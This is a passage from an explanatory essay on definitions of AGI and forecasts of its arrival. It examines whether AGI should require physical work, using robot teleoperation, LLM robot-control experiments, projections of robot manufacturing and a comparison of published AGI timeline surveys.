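Todd also concluded that AI met none of the prominent definitions, and listed tasks at which it was worse than almost everyone. They included managing projects that last more than a couple of days, dealing with people who try to cheat it, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Some of Todd's evidence predates GPT-6 and is out of date, such as the observations that models often failed at simple web navigation and couldn't beat children at Pokémon. Astra's scores on OSWorld 2.0 and ARC-AGI-3 make those two weaknesses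 look much less permanent, but the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI still does worse on longer projects.

People often reply that the intelligence already exists and only needs better software around it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 support this, since preserving the model's reasoning raised its score by 37 points without any change to the model. Todd answers that if nobody has built that software yet, we don't have AGI yet. Both can be right, because the model may have more ability than most tests show, but a task-based definition applies to the whole system as it currently exists.

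Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results. Agüera y Arcas argues that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of tasks, while Bach requires a system to learn from far less text. Musser says they disagree about what generality requires, not about what Astra can do. Goertzel, who has used Astra, found that it did nothing he couldn't do, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is a good reason to deny that Astra is superintelligent but an odd reason to deny that it is human-level, because a system that could do everything Goertzel does would be well above the human median.

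Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is right if household chores count. But he was responding to the idea that Astra matches all human *cognitive* abilities, so the interesting test of his claim would use only tasks on a screen.

Todd has another reason to avoid the label. If people hear that AGI is already here but see little change in their own lives, they may stop expecting AI to change much. Benchmarks can't test this concern, because it is about the effect of using the word, but it is still a reasonable consideration when choosing between two equally clear definitions.

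### Which verdicts depend on physical work

Dropping physical work would change few of the verdicts. The clearest change would be to the Metaculus criteria, which without the model car would require a two-hour Turing test and two written tests. The best models would almost certainly pass the written tests, so the verdict would depend on whether anyone ran a rigorous enough Turing test. The Charter's verdict would go from "not met" to "undecided", as the table shows. The coffee test would no longer apply, since its only task is a physical chore.

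The employment test would become easier but not trivial. It would include only the eight jobs on Nilsson's list that people can do almost entirely through a computer. AI could probably do a proofreader's job acceptably, but a paralegal has to keep track of a case for months, the kind of work at which Cotra and Todd found AI weakest.

The remaining definitions that the systems of 2026 fail, or probably fail, require no physical work. They include the drop-in remote worker, powerful AI, the strict version of "Competent AGI", the score out of 100, and cognitive-only definitions with stricter comparators, such as Davidson's. A critic of Huang can therefore argue from cognitive tasks alone. That could change quickly if scores on the Remote Labor Index keep rising, because an AI that matched freelancers on nearly every project would come close to being a drop-in remote worker but would still fail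 the coffee test.

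## Whether AI that masters cognitive work would soon master physical work

An AI that can do every remote job would keep failing the coffee test until robots catch up. If that happened within a year, AGI would arrive at almost the same date whether or not the definition included physical work, so the argument over physical work would hardly matter, but it would matter a great deal if robots needed another 20 years.

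Some people expect AI to master physical work soon after cognitive work. They argue that existing robots can already do many manual jobs when a person controls them, and that an AI that had mastered cognitive work could take over from that person. They also expect that AI researchers would quickly improve any robots that weren't good enough, and that AI could tell human workers what to do in the meantime. People who expect a long delay argue that robots need testing in the real world, that reliability comes slowly, and that someone has to build the robots.

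### What people can do through a robot

A fairly cheap robot can do a wide range of chores when a person teleoperates it. Students built a wheeled robot from about $30,000 in parts, and people have used it to vacuum, make coffee, empty a dishwasher, make a bed, do the laundry and cook a meal, all without sensitive fingers on the robot. About a third of the cost is for equipment that an AI operator wouldn't need.

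*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives older examples. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later built underwater structures with remote-controlled machines. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. These examples suggest that manual work does not always need a hand as good as a human one, though hook wearers can feel some of the force through the cable.

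If existing robots were good enough for most manual jobs, companies could already hire people in poor countries to control robots in rich ones. Few do. One exception is the London startup Prosper Robotics, where gamers in the Philippines use virtual reality headsets to control a prototype home robot called Alfie, according to HeraldNet's *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls*. Binder's explanation is that remote control makes financial sense only when a person can't be there. If an operator takes three times as long through a robot as a local worker takes by hand, the operator has to earn less than a third of the local wage for the company to save money, even if the robot is free. But some wage gaps are larger than that, so today's robots are probably also too expensive or too unreliable for most jobs.

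In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss whether humanoid robots are not very useful because of "bad bodies" or "bad brains". Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger problem. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, because a prototype may need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, supports Cotra's view of what robots can do, but it also supports Lee's view that they can't yet do it cheaply, day after day.

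The claim that AI could replace a robot's human operator is true by definition if controlling a robot counts as cognitive work, but it needs evidence if cognitive work means only ordinary office jobs. Binder argues that remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. That is plausible for planning a movement but less so for carrying it out, because an animator has time to redo a bad frame.

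### Language models at the controls

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and language models controlled the same robot. The robot has wheels and a tray but no arms, so the test requires almost no dexterity. The models could drive, turn, take photos, read a map and exchange messages with people in an office. Three people used the same tools through a web page, without knowing the layout or the tasks in advance. Each of the six models attempted each task five times.

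| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

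Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of any model, 40 per cent, against 95 per cent for people. The models made some basic mistakes, such as planning routes straight through walls. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then drove back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could take it. One model drove over the edge of some stairs while trying to photograph them to warn people.

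The people used the same wheels and camera, so the robot's body can't explain the gap. Nearly all of these failures were cognitive, so they don't refute the claim that an AI with full cognitive mastery could control a robot. They do show that the models of 2025 were much further from such mastery than their skill at mathematics suggested. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained to reason about physical space, scored only 27 per cent. That may be partly because it was a smaller model, but Google didn't say which version of Gemini it was based on.

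The test was small, with 30 attempts per model in a single office, and the models are now well out of date. Such results can change quickly, as a repeat of another experiment shows. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers who were not robotics experts split into two teams and tried to program four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude finished its tasks in about half the other team's time. Claude Opus 4.1, then the best Claude model, could not do the job alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

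Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands but gave no other help. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 averaged less than 10 minutes over three trials. Nobody had made a special effort to train it for robotics.

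But Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, with too little control to get it there. The volunteers' programs had also failed, although people could fetch the ball with a controller because they saw it drift and corrected the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and better supporting software.

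The two experiments tested planning and programming, where language models are strongest. Neither required a model to control individual joints or handle fragile objects. They suggest that AI will soon be able to set up and direct a robot but will take longer to master precise movements.

### How much AI could speed up robotics research

AI could also improve the robots themselves, by writing control software or designing better hands. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that making simulations realistic is mostly a programming and physics problem, so AI might solve it well before it could do all cognitive work. Robots could then get much of their missing training data from simulation.

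Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a reason to expect slower progress in robotics than in software. It estimated in early 2026 that AI could handle software tasks about 20 times longer than those in METR's tests when the results were easy and cheap to check. Most robotics research is harder to check. Testing a new way to fold towels, for example, takes a robot, some towels and several minutes per attempt.

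Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks this limits how fast AI in general can progress. In their *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises his argument that developers have to wait for systems to fail in real conditions before the systems can learn from those failures, and that people may not want to be test subjects.

Testing time limits a small laboratory much more than a company with a large fleet of robots, as long as the company can also find enough different homes to test in. To be 95 per cent sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours with one robot but only two and a half hours with 100 robots. Even for a standard of one failure in a million, 1,000 robots would need less than two weeks.

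Wear is harder to test this way, because even with a thousand robots, engineers can't find out in a week whether an elbow motor will last five years, although they can learn something by running it harder than normal. Lee's main example of slow progress is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver food along pavements. They seemed to work well when Lee visited them on a university campus, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Lee blames some mix of repairs, reliability, the need for human help and low profits. Smarter software would help with some of these problems, but it wouldn't stop parts from wearing out.

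### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Before robots are ready, AI could affect physical work by giving people instructions, which *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) calls "AI-directed human labour". Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and coordinate large projects. This needs no new robots, so it could start as soon as the AI was good enough.

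Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors and round down:

- Better advice could make the average worker about twice as productive, close to the best workers in the same firm.
- Better planning could make the average firm about three times as productive, close to the top firms.
- People who lost desk jobs could double the number of manual workers.

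The second factor is the most doubtful. Besides better plans, top firms often have better machines, products and locations, which AI advice can't supply immediately. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by not comparing the average firm with the very best. The first factor has a similar problem. A new roofer can get instructions through an earpiece on which tile to lift, but will still lack an experienced roofer's balance. Ten times as much building would also need far more timber and cranes. A tenfold gain is therefore better treated as an upper limit than a forecast, and Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note.

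Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society this way, at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything people do. He hopes that people wouldn't put up with it.

Directing people in manual work would not make an AI meet a definition that includes physical work, because people would still do the physical part. It could lengthen or shorten the gap between AI mastering cognitive work and mastering physical work. If AI made manual workers much more productive, companies would have less reason to replace them with robots. But cameras on millions of workers would record how people do manual jobs, which is the kind of data robot developers are paying for. The workers could also build the robot factories.

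### How quickly factories could build robots

Even perfect software would need robots to do physical work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), another Epoch AI study, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Production of humanoids had been doubling every six months. If that continued, it would reach about 75 million in 2031, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing rather than useful work.

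Demand for robots would jump if they could do most manual jobs. To estimate how production would respond, Denain and Rivière compared how much production grew each year before and after earlier jumps in demand.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
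| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 time | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 time | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones. They then imagine a jump in demand at the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, or growing it about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 and 2.2 gives annual output growing 3.5 to 5.5 times a year. After three years, production would be roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

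Those figures assume no shortages, so Denain and Rivière also checked what manufacturers would need. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money isn't a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 workers, most of whom wouldn't need advanced skills.

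The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that sit between a motor and a joint. They trade the motor's speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year. Each supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025, but only if no other industry bought any. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far more plentiful.

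Suppliers can expand, because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would need unusual luck. Very dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, since a design like Tesla's, with about 50 actuators in each hand, could require at least three times as many reducers per robot.

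These are small numbers next to the billions of people who do physical work. If one robot working day and night replaces three people on eight-hour shifts, replacing a billion workers would take about 333 million robots. Making that many would take 33 years at 10 million a year, and more than a century at 3 million a year. If production kept doubling every year after 2030 and no robots wore out, it would take between four and a half and six and a half years. Production would then reach the total about eight to nine years after the jump in demand, slightly faster than Lee's guess of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots.

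### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories. They leave out robots that help make more robots, which could make a big difference later. Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting feedback loop an "industrial explosion". It would require a whole set of factories, mines and machines that could make another set without human labour, though no single robot would have to copy itself.

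Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed in two ways. In the first, they calculate that American manufacturing takes about two years to produce goods worth as much as its buildings and machines, and they expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less. In the second, they suppose that a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But new factories are expensive, and building them in weeks would cost far more, which raises the estimate to a year or two. Cheap AI labour in design and management then brings it back to about a year.

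They expect the pace to increase as robots become cheaper, until the number of robots doubles in days or weeks. Their evidence for this limit is that fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that physics allows such speeds, but they don't help much in predicting when anyone could build machines that reproduce that quickly. The estimate of about a year has a much firmer basis.

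Binder reaches a similar figure by a more detailed method. He used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an automated economy could grow if it reinvested its output. With 2017 production methods, it would double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. The economy can't grow this fast now because extra factories are useless without extra workers.

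This rate applies only once the automated economy exists. Before then, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools that make them will be scarce at the start. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. That is near or above the top of Denain and Rivière's range, but much slower than copying software.

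Binder also argues that a few tasks only people can do would not prevent the explosion. If one task in 20 still needed people, everyone else could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output grows only about 3.6-fold for the same share of tasks, mainly because workers don't move. Binder's figure holds only if people can learn the remaining work quickly and live close enough to do it. Lee mentions jobs such as replacing cables on telephone poles and repairing equipment at a particular mine in Chile. Such jobs are scattered around the world, and each needs someone on site.

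### Skill, numbers and self-sufficiency

Davidson's distinction between performing a task, which takes one copy, and automating it, which takes many, also applies to robots. The coffee test and Metaculus's model car task each need only one robot, so a shortage of reducers wouldn't delay them. The Charter, read literally, also concerns ability, since a system can outperform people at most work before it replaces them. A shortage would delay the effects on jobs and growth, and AI would take longer to meet any definition that requires it to have taken over the work.

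The share of tasks that a definition requires also matters. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised machines and to hire people for the rest, because hiring someone to carry a box of parts to a machine is cheaper than using a humanoid robot. AI in such an economy would easily meet a definition that requires it to do most tasks, but might go decades without meeting one that requires it to do every task.

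Cotra's milestones combine ability with numbers. In Planned Obsolescence, she measures automation by what would happen to a sector if all the people in it stopped working:

- *Adequacy* is the point at which machines could keep producing something without people, however little.
- *Parity* is the point at which losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy* is the point at which the sector would produce more without people, because they only get in the way.

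Farming hasn't reached even adequacy, the lowest of the three levels. Tractors greatly increase the harvest, but they would stop without people. Cotra applies the levels to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything needed to make and run AI, such as chip factories, their equipment and power plants. AI research would be automated first because it is mostly cognitive. The resulting AI would then learn physical skills from much less data, and the remaining work would be to install it widely and build enough actuators.

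Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers a related milestone more useful than arguing about whether AGI has arrived: a population of AI systems that could survive without people. If every human died, the systems would have to maintain their own hardware and keep multiplying. Ability alone wouldn't be enough, because they would also need enough robots already in place. Cotra counts this requirement as an advantage of the milestone. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the ability (her reasons are in Planned Obsolescence).

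Lee also doubts that AI could soon become self-sufficient, because much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those jobs by then, because doing so is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Both think it would help to track how many people AI still depends on. Cotra guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions.

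Forecasts of parity give a rough estimate of the gap. According to Redwood Research, Cotra's median for production parity is about two and a half years after her median for research parity. Redwood Research's own medians are three and a half to four years apart, for a slightly harder physical milestone that includes winning wars.

Subtracting medians like this overstates the expected wait. Suppose research parity is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 8 years, and production parity then takes another 1, 2 or 5 years, also with equal chances. Adding every possible pair gives nine totals with a median of 7 years. That is 3 years after the 4-year median for research parity, although the median wait between the two is 2 years. The chance of a long delay at either stage pushes the later median back.

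Research parity is also an easier milestone than mastery of all cognitive work, since people could still be better at many parts of research. If Cotra is right, AI that had mastered cognitive work would therefore be less than two and a half years from production parity. That seems too short for all manual jobs, because it takes time to build robots and prove that they last. It seems reasonable for chores that people can already do by operating existing robots, and AI might pass the coffee test even sooner.

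## How forecasts change with the definition

Cotra's medians are two and a half years apart, a small gap compared with the range of published median forecasts for AGI, which runs from 2027 to 2116. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Definitions explain some of this range, but forecasts that differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical work usually also differ in how strict the rest of the definition is, who made them and when.

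### Why an extra requirement can't bring AGI forward

If a definition of AGI requires both cognitive and physical ability, AGI arrives only when AI has both. Adding a requirement can therefore make a person's forecast date later or leave it unchanged, but can't make it earlier.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 per cent chance that AI will master cognitive work by 2030 and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it will also have mastered physical work by then. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. The forecaster can truthfully say that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 if the definition covers only cognitive work, but probably won't if it also covers physical work.

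A few more invented numbers show what happens to the median:

| By the end of | Chance of mastering cognitive work | Chance of mastering physical work too, if so | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 2030 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 2033 | 70% | 72% | 50% |
| 2036 | 75% | 85% | 64% |

Requiring physical work moves this forecaster's median from 2028 to 2033. If the forecaster were sure that robots would master physical work no later than AI mastered non-physical work, every number in the third column would be 100 per cent and the two medians would be the same.

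The rule also covers any other added requirement, such as a cost limit or a stricter comparator, and is useful for checking published forecasts. If a definition with more requirements has an earlier forecast date, the extra requirements can't be the reason. The forecasts came from different people, were made at different times, or were based on different understandings of the words.

### The main forecasts

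In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports their forecasts for human-level AI under two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", again with machines doing the work better and more cheaply. For both, the survey asked researchers to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, as on a jury. The median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

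Metaculus collects forecasts continuously and from a wider group of people. In late October 2026, its median forecast for the first "general AI", which has to assemble a model car, was 8 November 2030. Its median forecast for the first "weakly general AI", which needs no robot, was 3 September 2027. A weakly general system has to pass a typed Turing test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game.

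The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's definition of AGI. A commercially available system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, compared with human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In the general formula for task-based definitions, $T$ is therefore 0.9 for each occupation and $k$ is 5.

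In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates would be later without that assumption. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by the even chance of arrival by 2050 gives only a 40 per cent overall chance by that year. The experts also gave a 75 per cent chance of arrival by 2065, again assuming AGI arrives this century. Drawing a straight line between the two dates puts their overall median at about 2057.

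The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, expects AGI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to "automate all white-collar work" will arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Company leaders give similar dates. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes that forecast as unlikely to come true.

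| Forecast | Standard | Physical work | Who answered, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | all of it | 1,714 AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
| FAOL | "all occupations are fully automatable" | all of it | 774 AI researchers, October 2023 | 2116 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests on a computer | none | about 1,800 forecasters, October 2026 | September 2027 |
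| Metaculus, general AI | Three harder tests on a computer, and a model car | one task | about 1,900 forecasters, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| LEAP, experts | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | none | AI experts, April and May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | The same | none | superforecasters, April and May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
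| AI Futures Project | "automate all white-collar work" | none | the project's forecasters, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | none | Legg, November 2026 | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, AGI | The full range of human cognitive abilities | none | Hassabis, October 2026 | within two to three years |

### Every task and every occupation

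The largest gap in the table is between two questions that both include physical work. "Every task" includes tiling a roof, and "all occupations" includes roofers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022. Researchers were assigned one of the two questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views.

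The size of the gap depends on which probability one looks at. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the dates for 20 and 80 per cent under the original method:

| Chance | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

The year 2843 is unreliable because half of the respondents gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years away, and the curves that AI Impacts fitted to the answers assume that full automation will eventually happen. But the pattern shows that the 69 years come from the many researchers who thought FAOL was very unlikely ever to happen, since their answers make the average date much later. Adamczewski found that the probabilities researchers gave for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 formed two large clusters,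 one near 0 per cent and the other near 100, so few researchers held the view that the date of 2116 seems to represent.

A framing effect occurs when the way a question is asked changes people's answers. The 2024 preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discusses the gap under the heading "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL". In the final version, Grace and colleagues write more cautiously that they don't know the cause, and that the gap would seem to be a framing effect if both questions are about the same event.

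The order of the questions may explain part of the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. Before giving a date for FAOL, researchers had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Researchers asked about HLMI did not answer these questions first. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs.

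*High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, by a former employee of AI Impacts, considers several other explanations. One is that researchers took "task" to mean mental work and "occupation" to include manual work. Physical work would then explain much of the gap, and the researchers would expect robots to need more than 50 years to match human hands, even with help from AI that had mastered all mental tasks.

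The survey contains good evidence that the difficulty of physical work isn't the main reason for the gap between forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). Among researchers who gave probabilities for 2043, the median was 30 per cent for HLMI and 2 per cent for FAOL, Adamczewski reports. For the job of AI researcher it was 10 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. AI researchers do hardly any physical work, so robots' clumsiness can't explain the fall from 30 to 10 per cent. Respondents even expected machines to be able to replace surgeons before AI researchers. Asking about a whole job seems to make people more sceptical, whether or not the job is physical. They may think of a task as narrow and well defined, and of a job as also involving vague responsibilities.

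The surveyed researchers also didn't expect physical tasks to take especially long. Grace and colleagues asked them about 39 individual tasks, counting a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year. The researchers gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033. These included folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothes shop employee, and building any LEGO set from instructions with a general-purpose robot. They expected wiring a new house to become feasible much later, but they expected the same of three tasks that involve no physical work: writing a publishable machine learning paper, proving new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

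Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and combined the answers. He drew a smooth curve through the three pairs of year and probability that each researcher had given, and he gave the HLMI and FAOL groups equal weight. For each year, he then took the median of the researchers' probabilities, whereas Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. The result is a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103.

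He did this because of how articles reported the survey. Of the articles he checked that cited it, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of those six would think AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2047, and would not learn from them that a different wording had produced 2116.

Using a combined date makes it harder for people to pick the answer they like. But if the two groups of researchers were picturing different events, the combined date of 2073 is not a forecast of either event. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the forecasts is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The safest conclusion from the survey is that AI researchers had no stable view of when machines would outperform people at everything.

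Another comparison from the survey, with the definition unchanged, supports this. Half of the researchers gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which HLMI would reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers put an even chance of HLMI in 2057, 34 years away, while the second group's put it in 2040, 17 years away. Researchers' answers also change over time for no obvious reason. When some participants from 2016 answered again in 2019, in the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

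### How much later the robot makes it

The best way to isolate the effect of physical work is to compare forecasts made by the same people at the same time. Cotra's medians for automating AI research and AI production allow this comparison, though the two milestones also differ in other ways. Metaculus's two questions draw on much the same community, and their medians were three years and two months apart in October 2026.

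The general question's other requirements, including its Turing test, are also stricter, so its date would probably be later even without the model car. Three years is therefore a reasonable upper limit on how much time these forecasters add for the robot, which only has to complete one task once.

Their estimate has also fallen quickly. In late October 2025, the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. Over the next year, the first date moved by only six weeks but the second came forward by two years and seven months, shrinking the gap between them from five years and eight months to three years and two months. 80,000 Hours still found a median of 2033 for general AI in February 2026, so most of the change came after that. Better robots may be one reason, but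 forecasters may also have become more confident about the other requirements.

LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, yet its experts expect AGI about 20 years later than Metaculus's forecasters expect a system that can build the car. This seems to break the rule that an extra requirement can't make AGI arrive sooner. If the same people had made both forecasts, they would have to believe that LEAP's cognitive standard is much harder to meet than anything in Metaculus's question, including the robotics task.

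LEAP's definition requires a system to beat most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, from law to animation, and to be on sale at a limited price. Metaculus's definition requires test scores and a few demonstrations. 80,000 Hours calls the Metaculus definition too strict because it includes robotics, but also too lenient because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. That leniency would be a good reason for one person to forecast a later date for LEAP's AGI than for Metaculus's.

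The gap between LEAP's later answer and Metaculus's median also depends on when the forecasts were made. With Metaculus's median from February 2026, two months before LEAP's survey, the gap would have been 17 years instead of 20. Metaculus's forecasters then moved their date more than two years earlier, and LEAP's experts might have done the same if someone had asked them again in October.

Different people can also give very different dates for the same definition. 80,000 Hours compares three groups that used Metaculus's definition of general AI, robot included:

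- Thirty-three superforecasters in 2022 had a median forecast of a 25 per cent chance by 2048.
- Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had thought much more about AI, gave about 28 per cent by 2030 in a forecast from 2023.
- Metaculus's own forecasters gave 25 per cent by 2029 in February 2026.

The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, which explains part of the difference. Self-selection probably explains another part, because people who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to join Samotsvety or answer questions about AGI on Metaculus.

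A comparison between LEAP and the AI Futures Project supports the same conclusion. Neither counts physical work. The AI Futures Project has the stricter standard, since its AI has to be better than top experts, whereas LEAP's only has to beat the 90th percentile. The stricter standard should have the later forecast, but Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35 per cent chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts give only a 25 per cent chance by 2039, even assuming that AGI comes this century. Lifland and colleagues' assumption of no slowdown could explain some of the difference, but most of it must come from who made the forecasts and when.

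The next table collects these comparisons. The shifts are in the median date, except in the third row, which uses the date by which the chance reaches 25 per cent.

| What changes | What stays the same | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about all occupations, not all tasks | survey and type of researcher | 69 years |
| Asking for a probability, not a year | definition of HLMI, survey and type of researcher | 17 years |
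| Superforecasters in 2022 or Samotsvety in 2023 | Metaculus's definition of general AI | about 19 years |
| Weakly general or general AI | website and date | 3 years 2 months |
| October 2025 or October 2026 | Metaculus's definition of general AI | 2 years 7 months |
| Automating AI research or AI production | forecaster (Cotra) | about 2½ years |

Only the fourth and sixth rows involve adding physical work, and both also add other requirements. Among people who expect AGI within about a decade, physical work therefore seems to explain two or three years of the difference between forecasts, perhaps four for someone with Redwood Research's views. That is small compared with the effects of who answers and how the question is worded.

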